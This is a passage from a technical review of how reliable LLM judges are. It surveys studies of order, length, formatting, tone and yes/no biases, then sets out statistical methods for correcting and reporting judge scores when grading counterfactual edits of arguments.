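| Length | possibly | possibly | possibly | yes |
| Readiness to say yes | no | yes | as generous marks | no |
| Random variation | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### The order of the texts

To test for order bias, researchers show a judge the same two texts twice and swap their order the second time. If the judge picks whichever text comes first both times, it has chosen a different text each time, so something other than quality determined its choice.

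In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran this test on 17 judges, with reasoning switched off or minimized where possible. On average, swapping changed 9.9% of verdicts on MT-Bench's chatbot answers and 17.3% on JudgeBench, a harder set where one answer is objectively correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer than 4% of their verdicts on both sets, while GPT-5.4 changed about 11%.

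Some of these changes are due to chance. MiniMax M2.7 changed 18.1% of its MT-Bench verdicts after the order was swapped, and Qwen 3 8B changed 18.9%. When nothing was changed, Qwen's agreement with itself was 0.992 and MiniMax's was 0.888. Order therefore explains nearly all of Qwen's changes and probably much less of MiniMax's. Qwen's results also show that a judge can be almost perfectly consistent on repeated inputs and still be badly biased.

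Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, correct for chance by subtracting the share of verdicts that change when they send the same prompt again. For five LLMs from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, swapping changed at most 6 more verdicts per 100 than repeating the prompt did. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, it changed at least 21 more.

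Order bias has nearly disappeared when the newest judges compare chatbot answers, but it can be large when the two texts are similar. GPT-OSS-120B changed 5.2% of its verdicts on MT-Bench when the order was swapped. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), where judges had to pick a winner between two summaries, the same model changed 24% and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed 53%. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which also tested summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on 908 pairs. It chose the second text both times in 794 of those pairs and the first text both times in only one.

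Two edits of the same review have even more in common than two summaries, so I expect order to matter when a judge compares edits too, especially if it cannot declare a tie. Order bias between candidates can't affect SES, because each SES prompt contains only one argument.

### Length

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that LLM judges tended to prefer longer answers. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether this is still true.

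Norman and colleagues took existing pairs of MT-Bench answers and correlated the difference in length with the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges they audited. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 pairs in which one answer was mostly a padded version of the other, typically 178 words against 64. Its score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

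| Judge | Correlation with length, existing answers | Preference for the longer answer, padded pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

The models are the same, so the difference must come from the tests, and both results can be right. Existing answers also differ in accuracy, clarity and coverage, which can easily outweigh a mild preference for length, so length may rarely decide those comparisons. The padded pairs have the same content and differ in little except length, so length may often decide the verdict there.

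The correlations are still surprisingly low. Chen and colleagues found that surface features such as length partly predict MT-Bench's human votes, so we might expect some correlation even from an unbiased judge that agreed with people. How the correlations were calculated could partly explain this. For example, if the researchers did not recalculate the length difference after swapping the answers, the results from the two orders would largely cancel out.

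Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. Each of the five judges chose the complete version in at least 88% of cases, so even Claude Sonnet 4 did not simply choose the shorter text.

The newest LLM judges seem to be biased against padding. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, all five LLMs from 2026 showed this bias, although the prompt told them to ignore length. An earlier version of the test padded only the worse answer, so a judge with this bias would easily pick the right one.

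Length bias matters most when a rewrite competes with a minimal edit. The minimal edit "The acting was superb, and two hours felt like one" has ten words, like the original. The rewrite "A joy from start to finish; I would happily go again next week" has 13. A judge biased towards longer text would tend to favour the rewrite, even though the edit is supposed to be minimal. A bias against padding might favour the minimal edit, but it could also favour a rewrite that cut a long review to a single sentence. Two minimal edits usually differ too little in length for either bias to matter much.

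These studies all used pairs, so they leave open whether a longer argument is more likely to get a yes from the SES judge.

### Layout and tone

Layout had a larger effect than length on most of Soumik's judges. Four of the five strongly preferred text with headings, bullets and bold type to the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored +0.10. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. This bias should rarely affect edit scores, because edits normally keep the original's layout, but a generator that adds formatting could gain an unfair advantage.

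Tone is harder to control. Lukassen and colleagues found that it still swayed the 2026 judges, using answers to mathematics and science questions that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict while others changed almost none, so the rewriting may sometimes also have made the answer less clear. An edit that turns a negative review positive has to change the tone, so a judge comparing two such edits could be reacting to how enthusiastic they sound rather than how well they were edited.

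### Readiness to say yes

A judge that approves too easily can look accurate if most of the texts are good. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 LLMs judged feedback on students' faulty code. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with those two rates would still be right about 91% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other judge, but it also accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%.

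More recent models can also have high agreement but poor detection. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether LLMs could find bad items among pairs of nearly identical sentences. Gemini 3.8 Flash had 90% agreement but found only 39% of the bad items. Only 19 items were bad, so the 39% is imprecise.

LLM judges can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge compared answers to legal questions with official answers. It rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct and accepted only about 3% of those that people considered wrong. It was strict about answers that were true but incomplete. Graders of counterfactual edits usually have no official answer to compare against.

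The prompt can also make a judge more generous. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) gave a yes/no judge worked examples before it graded answers to questions about videos. When the answer in most of the examples was yes, the judge accepted 19.5 to 29.5 percentage points more answers than people did. With balanced or mostly negative examples, its acceptance rate was within 2.5 points of people's. The study used only one mostly positive set of examples per dataset, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The SES prompts contain no worked examples, but anyone who adds some should balance them.

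The form of the question also affects LLMs' answers. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that rephrasing questions as yes/no questions significantly changed the answers in English, German and Polish. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang (2026) tested three possible causes in ten recent models: a preference for the word "yes", for whichever option comes first, or for approving. To separate these, Huang posed the same moral dilemmas in terms of approving and opposing, reversed the order of the options, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

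The direction of the bias varied by model. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the last option. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had almost no preference between "yes" and "no", but it had a bias of 0.42 towards approval, even when it answered with neutral labels. Such biases can strongly affect judgments of moral dilemmas because these have no agreed answer. The biases are probably weaker when the question is whether a premise supports an argument.

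Wrong acceptances raise a simple approval rate, and wrong rejections lower it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of bad outputs and rejects 10% of good ones. This judge overrates systems with fewer than 75% good outputs and underrates those with more.

SES behaves differently, because the judge also answers two questions about the original argument. Let t be the probability of a yes when yes is correct and f the probability of a yes when no is correct, and suppose the answers are independent. On average,

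score of a good edit = t × (t − f)

score of a bad edit = f × (t − f)

The difference between them is (t − f)². The table shows this for a generator that makes good edits 60% of the time. The last judge has roughly the rates that Jain and colleagues found.

| Judge | t | f | Edits accepted | SES | Good edit minus bad edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.00 | 60% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Fairly reliable | 0.90 | 0.10 | 58% | 0.46 | 0.64 |
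| Inclined to say yes | 0.98 | 0.40 | 75% | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Inclined to say no | 0.60 | 0.02 | 37% | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Says yes to nearly everything | 0.96 | 0.75 | 88% | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The last judge accepts 88% of the edits, but the SES is only 0.18 because the judge usually accepts premise *p2* for the original argument too. The subtraction in the formula keeps this from inflating the score, but the score still barely reflects the quality of the edits. If one generator produced ten percentage points more good edits than another, its SES would be only 0.004 higher.

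The judge inclined to say yes and the judge inclined to say no separate good edits from bad ones equally well, but one gives the generator twice the other's score. In practice, a judge that wrongly accepts *p2* for the original will probably accept it for a bad edit too, so bad edits should score somewhat lower than calculated here.

### Random variation

*The Coin Flip Judge?* measures how much verdicts vary when a judge repeats the same comparison. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. The verdict never changed for about a third of the pairs, while for 28% of them, more than 20% of the verdicts differed from the most common one.

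These rates overstate ordinary randomness because the order of the answers also varied between repeats and the researchers deliberately chose answers of similar quality. The judges also ran at a temperature of 1, which allows some randomness in word choice. At a temperature of 0, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times at this setting on one cloud platform. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts overall, but about 40% on the items where it changed any. When Lukassen and colleagues sent the same prompt twice, the 2026 judges they tested changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts on everyday questions.

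In SES, random errors by the judge lower the scores of good edits more than they raise the scores of bad ones. If each answer is independently right 90% of the time, a good edit gets its point in only 0.9³ = 73% of cases, because all three answers have to be right. A bad edit correctly scores 0 in about 92% of cases, because one correct "no" about the edit is enough, whatever the judge answers about the original. A strong generator therefore loses more from random errors than a weak one.

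### What the remedies achieve

Soumik tested several remedies on two sets of answers. In MT-Bench, people called 24% of the sampled pairs a tie. In LLMBar, one answer is always clearly better, but the other has some superficial appeal. The table shows the change in agreement with the human labels, in percentage points. In the combined method, the judge gives its reasoning and marks on five criteria, and sees the answers in both orders.

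| Judge | Swap: MT-Bench | Swap: LLMBar | Reasoning: MT-Bench | Reasoning: LLMBar | Combined: MT-Bench | Combined: LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 | −4.0 | +7.2 | +13.0 | +11.5 | +4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 | −1.5 | +2.0 | +3.0 | +7.5 | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | −6.5 | +1.0 | +4.0 | +4.5 | −13.0 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 | −11.1 | +0.4 | +3.0 | +0.7 | −8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 | −7.5 | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −7.0 |

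**Judging each pair in both orders** doubles the number of calls. Soumik kept a verdict only if it was the same in both orders and otherwise recorded a tie. This helps when many pairs are true ties. On LLMBar a tie always counts as an error, so swapping the order lowered every judge's agreement. The loss would matter less if a person judged the tied pairs.

Lukassen and colleagues avoided ties by averaging probabilities over both orders of the texts. They used eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. All eight had an order bias. Averaging removes this bias exactly, because each text appears once in each position. Accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

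**Repeating the judgement** reduces only random errors. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts about 87% of the time. Three repeats raised this to 90% and 11 repeats to 95%, but on the less stable pairs 15 repeats reached only 90%. For SES, taking the majority of three answers to each question would raise the chance of getting all three questions right from 73% to 92%, but would take nine calls instead of three. This estimate assumes that the errors are random, so it doesn't hold for a judge that misunderstands the argument every time.

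Grading the same edit several times is more useful for judging individual edits than for comparing generators. In Ayyagari's tests, the changes in Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts between runs mostly averaged out over hundreds of items, and the models at the top of its ranking stayed the same in all ten runs. The limited number of test items caused more uncertainty than these changes did, so someone comparing generators would usually do better to grade more edits than to grade the same ones again.

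**Using several judges** helps less than the number of votes suggests, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 between the votes in juries of MiniMax models and above 0.94 in juries of Qwen3 models. If votes have a correlation of ρ, n of them are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, so five votes with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.3.

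Jain and colleagues caught more invalid feedback by changing the voting rule for their 14 judges. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four votes against were enough to reject an item, the judges caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The largest error in any system's estimated share of valid feedback fell from 4.8 to 2.8 percentage points, after the researchers had repaired missing answers. The method required 14 calls per item and human labels to choose the threshold, and it still accepted more than two thirds of the invalid feedback.

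**Reasoning before the verdict** was the safest remedy in Soumik's tests because it never lowered agreement, though only Claude Sonnet 4's agreement rose much. It needs only one call, but the judge writes more. It also increased the preference for padded answers in four of the five judges, and GPT-4o's score for that preference rose from −0.04 to +0.26.

Asking a judge for still more reasoning seems to help little. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a higher reasoning setting changed each judge's overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point. In Haonan Huang's experiments, reasoning changed the size and mix of the yes/no biases but did not reliably remove them.

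## How should a judge's score be checked and reported?

Many comparisons between a judge and people are too small to show whether the judge's scores can be trusted. For example, Huang and colleagues checked SES on only 50 edits and found a kappa of 0.44. A larger sample could easily have given a very different figure.

### How many edits to label

If chance agreement (p_e) is 0.5, a kappa of 0.44 corresponds to 72% raw agreement (p_o). The standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies from sample to sample, is roughly

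SE(κ) ≈ √(p_o × (1 − p_o) / n) / (1 − p_e) = √(0.72 × 0.28 / 50) / 0.5 ≈ 0.13

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, here from 0.19 to 0.69. The judge's agreement with the experts could therefore be anywhere from poor to about as high as their agreement with each other (0.68). The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many edits, or 200.

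Under the same assumptions, the interval for the experts' own kappa runs from about 0.48 to 0.88. The two intervals overlap, but because the judge and the experts graded the same edits, comparing the two kappas directly is more precise. One way to do this is the bootstrap, which draws 50 edits at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the kappas. Doing this thousands of times shows how much the difference varies.

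*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) had an even smaller sample. The researchers used two programs to extract the passages behind a model's predictions in ten human-rights cases, and a legal expert chose passages by hand. A second expert and three LLM judges then decided whether each of the 30 sets of passages supported the finding of a violation, and whether it was enough to establish one. The highest kappa was 0.40, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.71. Only two of the 18 intervals for different judges, questions and prompts lay clearly above zero, and the researchers conclude that the agreement scores are not reliable. Labelling more cases would have been expensive, since the expert work had already cost thousands of euros.

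Thirty sets of passages from ten cases also carry less information than thirty from thirty different cases, because a judge that misunderstands a case may get all three sets from that case wrong. Several edits of the same original text raise the same problem. The solution is to resample whole groups. For instance, *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* uses a bootstrap that draws each hateful message together with all its replies.

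### Correcting the score for the judge's errors

If people have labelled enough edits, their labels can also correct the judge's score. Let TPR be the share of good edits that the judge approves and FPR the share of bad edits that it approves. If a share θ of a generator's edits is good, the judge approves a share

q = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × FPR

Solving for θ gives the true share of good edits:

θ = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

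Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends it for LLM judges. For SES, an edit could count as approved if its item scores 1.

Take a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.4. If it approves 68% of one generator's edits and 58% of another's, the corrected shares are

(0.68 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.56 and (0.58 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.36

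The judge overrated both generators and understated the gap between them. The correction doubles that gap from 10 points to 20, but it also doubles the random error, so the evidence that the first generator is better is no stronger than before.

The two error rates are themselves estimates, which adds further uncertainty. With n judged edits, and human labels for m₁ good and m₀ bad ones, the variance (the square of the standard error) is approximately

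[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Suppose the judge graded 200 edits from the first generator, and people labelled 50 good and 50 bad edits to measure the error rates.

| Estimate for the first generator | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw approval rate | 0.68 | 0.62 to 0.74 |
| Corrected, treating the error rates as exact | 0.56 | 0.43 to 0.69 |
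| Corrected, with uncertain error rates | 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.76 |

The raw rate has the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't even contain the true share of 0.56.

In the guide's example, about 200 human labels are enough for an interval narrower than 0.1. The example is favourable because the judge approves 30% of all outputs and 30% of bad ones, so the corrected share is 0 and the method cuts off the negative half of the interval. For the generator in the table, a random sample of 200 labels would leave an interval about 0.22 wide, even if the judge graded an unlimited number of edits. Narrowing it to 0.1 would take more than 900 labels.

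Two studies had this problem. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), 48 labels for each of two systems gave an interval of −0.146 to +0.197 for the difference between them, too wide to say which system was better. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often LLMs recommended items that were not in a catalogue. On one dataset, people had found only three such items to use in measuring one of the judge's error rates, and three of the four corrected values were negative, which is impossible for a share. The researchers kept the raw rates as their main result.

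*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a better example of reporting. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from peer reviews were similar. The paper gives the counts behind both error rates. The judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The paper's intervals account for uncertainty in these rates and for differences between papers. It also acknowledges an untested assumption that the judge has the same error rates when both comments come from people. The labelled set contained no such pairs.

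### When error rates differ between generators

That assumption matters most when the correction uses one pair of error rates for two generators. Suppose a judge approves 90% of the good edits from both generators, but approves 40% of the bad edits from generator A and 50% of the bad edits from generator B, whose mistakes are harder to spot.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's approval rate | 0.66 | 0.68 |
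| Corrected with A's error rates | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Corrected with each generator's own rates | 0.52 | 0.45 |

Generator A is better by seven points, but the raw scores put B ahead by two. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates on A's edits widens B's false lead to four points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this happens with real judges. The key quantity is J = TPR − FPR, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that approves good and bad answers equally often. Because the correction divides by J, a low J magnifies any mistake in the error rates. The table shows J for two judges that graded Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to MMLU-Pro questions.

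| Subject and judge | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 | −0.253 to 0.016 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 | −0.140 to 0.082 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 | −0.456 to −0.125 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 | −0.505 to −0.190 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Mistral Large had the same difficulty as the judge from Gemma's own family, so self-preference can't fully explain it. With shared error rates, one biology comparison ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence.

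Fiedler recommends reporting J for each generator and the difference between these values, both with intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the generators should not share error rates. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe, because it may be wide. The check also requires human labels for every generator, which removes much of the expected saving.

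A judge can have particular trouble scoring generators that are better than it is. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) used GPT-4's answers to exam questions as the answer key. They compared Claude Sonnet with invented models made by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers. Where Claude and GPT-4 had made the same mistake, the corrected model lost a point because its answer no longer matched GPT-4's. They prove that this kind of grading reverses the models' true ranking on questions with two possible answers if every model is right wherever the judge is right, and sometimes where the judge is wrong. Similarly, a judge that fails to detect that an edit must remove a flaw in an argument may give a lower score to the better edit, which removes it.

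### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, avoids sharing error rates. People label a random sample of one generator's edits, and the judge grades those edits and many more. The estimate is

judge's average on the many edits + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labelled edits

For example, suppose the judge approves 68% of 2,000 edits. On another 200, it approves 70% and people approve 57%. The judge's approval rate is 13 points too high on the labelled edits, so the estimated human approval rate is 0.68 − 0.13 = 0.55. The method needs new human labels for each generator, but it works even if the judge's errors differ between generators.

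If the judge's verdicts match human labels poorly, they add more noise than information. An improved version therefore takes a weighted average of this estimate and one based on the human labels alone, giving the latter more weight when the judge is poor. In theory, this average with the best weights never does worse than the human labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) finds that methods of this kind make better use of yes/no verdicts than the correction that uses two error rates.

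The table compares the methods for the generator with 56% good edits and the judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.4. It assumes 200 random edits with human labels and an unlimited number of judge verdicts.

| Method | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Correction with two error rates | 0.22 |
| Human labels alone | 0.14 |
| Prediction-powered inference, with the best weights | 0.12 |

The correction with two error rates is worse here than ignoring the judge. It can still be worthwhile when the same labels are used for many generators, provided the judge's error rates are the same for all of them.

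Dorner and colleagues prove, for yes/no verdicts and random samples, that no unbiased method can use a judge to make n human labels worth more than n/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. In the example, ρ² is 0.28, so 200 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts are worth at most about 280 human labels alone, however many edits the judge grades.

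They also prove that a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed if its verdicts are right no more often than the generator's outputs are good. If 85% of a generator's edits are good and the judge assesses 80% of them correctly, 100 human labels with the judge are worth at most 200 without it. In their experiments, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged much weaker ones and, slightly, in one case where the judge gave probabilities instead of hard verdicts. The limit can be higher when judging is much easier than writing, which may be true of edits that only have to change a review's sentiment.

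High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will save any hand-labelling. Suppose 90% of a generator's edits are good and a judge approves 90% at random. It will agree with people on 82% of edits, and its average score will be exactly right. But ρ is 0, so its verdicts contain no information about which edits are good. Nobody could know that its average was right without labelling edits by hand.

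### Can the judge replace a human rater?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether an LLM can replace a human rater. The test needs labels from at least three people, usually on 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave out one person and use the others' labels as the standard.
2. On each item, check whether the judge or the person left out agrees with the others more often. If they tie, both get credit.
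3. Compare the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the person with the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge.
4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's share, because human labels cost more. The researchers suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for online workers.
5. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than what remains.
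6. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose Ana, Ben and the judge approve an edit, and Carl rejects it. With Carl left out, the judge agrees with both remaining people and Carl agrees with neither, so the judge wins. With Ana left out, she and the judge both agree with Ben but not Carl, so they tie.

Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one LLM passed the test with some form of prompting. GPT-4o beat nine of the ten raters at labelling sentiment in CEBaB, the restaurant reviews that Klein later used, while Mistral 7B beat only one. No model passed on MT-Bench, although GPT-4o agreed with the majority label on 68% of items and pairs of experts agreed with each other on 66%. The experts had labelled only about 82 items each, which may have been too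 few to show that GPT-4o was good enough, so failing the test does not prove that a person would do better.

A pass is also limited evidence of a judge's quality. With an allowance of 0.2, a judge can pass even if it is somewhat worse than the experts. The test is also easier to pass when the human raters are careless, because they set the standard. A judge that approves everything could pass when nearly all the edits are good, though Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test for unbalanced labels. Since the test concerns individual labels, a judge that passes can still favour one generator.

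### Agreement among judges

Human labels are expensive, but checking a judge against a second LLM isn't enough, because two LLMs can agree with each other and still disagree with human experts. In the November 2026 study of counterspeech (replies that oppose hate speech), twelve open models judged replies that experts had already rated. When asked which of two replies to the same message was more coherent, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.764, while OLMo agreed with the experts at 0.214.

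The gap was wider on whether a reply could be used without editing. With one type of prompt, OLMo agreed with Qwen 2.5 72B at 0.746 and with the experts at −0.007, slightly below chance. Across all qualities and prompts, OLMo's average kappa for pairs of replies to the same message was 0.390 with the other models and 0.107 with the experts.

Judges that make the same mistakes agree with each other. When the models rated single replies, four of them gave every reply the lowest mark in 47 of their 48 combinations of model, prompt and quality. Any two of these four would have agreed on nearly every reply without distinguishing good replies from bad ones.

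The experts rated each reply separately, and the researchers turned those ratings into preferences. About half the pairs were ties, so a model that often picked a winner would have disagreed with the experts on many of them, which may explain part of the gap. Current models might also do better than the older ones tested, but only a comparison with experts could establish that, even if the newer models agreed with each other.

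### A procedure for scoring edits

In their study of 21 judges, Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa, swapping the order of the texts, repeating each judgement at least three times, and using at least two benchmarks, one about preference and one about correctness. If a judge nearly always repeats its verdicts, they also advise checking for order bias before calling it reliable.

They illustrate the need for kappa with MT-Bench, where 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement alone can't explain that gap, because at the one-third rate they assume, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The 85% figure excludes pairs that people called ties, but the kappa apparently includes them. With the full table of counts, readers could calculate both measures on the same items.

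The protocol is for judges in general. Someone scoring counterfactual edits could adapt it as follows.

**1. People should label real edits by hand.** The edits should be a random sample from each generator, ideally about 200. There should be at least two raters, to measure the human ceiling (how well raters agree with each other), or three for the alternative annotator test. They should grade validity, minimality and coherence separately and check every part of the condition, including whether the old premise still fits the argument. The labelling form should hide the generator's name and the judge's verdict. In the study of LLM recommenders, the form showed the verdict, which the researchers acknowledge could have influenced the labels.

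If most edits are good, a random sample may contain too few bad ones to measure the false positive rate. Labelling extra edits that the judge rejected would find more bad ones, but would distort both error rates unless the analysis gives those edits less weight.

**2. The check should include control edits with known answers.** The table shows four such edits for the bakery argument, where the new premise "Most new customers mentioned the lower prices" has to support the argument in place of the premise about the sign.

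| Control | Text | Valid? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited copy | Sales at the bakery rose in March, so the new sign must be drawing customers. | no | yes |
| Near miss | Sales at the bakery rose in March, so the new sign and the lower prices must be drawing customers. | no | yes |
| Full rewrite | A queue forms outside the bakery every morning now, so cheap bread must be what people want. | yes | no |
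| Good edit | Sales at the bakery rose in March, so the lower prices must be drawing customers. | yes | yes |

The controls include the good edit because a judge that rejected everything would get the first two right. Controls can also reveal a fault in the score itself. For example, SES gives the near miss a full point.

Thirty controls of each kind are enough to find serious problems. If the judge rejects all 30 copies, its true rate of accepting copies could still be nearly 10%. The TPR and FPR should exclude the controls, because a generator's own mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones.

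**3. Researchers should run the judge more than once**, repeating at least part of the grading with the same prompt. If the judge compares pairs, they should also swap the order of each pair. They should settle the prompt's wording on a separate set of edits, since a prompt tuned on the labelled sample will look better than it is.

**4. Publish enough for someone else to redo the calculation.**

- The judge's exact model version, the date, the full prompt and the settings
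- For each generator, a table of how many good and bad edits the judge approved and rejected
- Kappa between the judge and people, and between people, with intervals that treat edits of the same original as a group
- The raw score and the corrected one, with its interval and the method of correction
- Separate results for validity, minimality and coherence, and for each type of control
- The edits themselves, with every human label and every verdict
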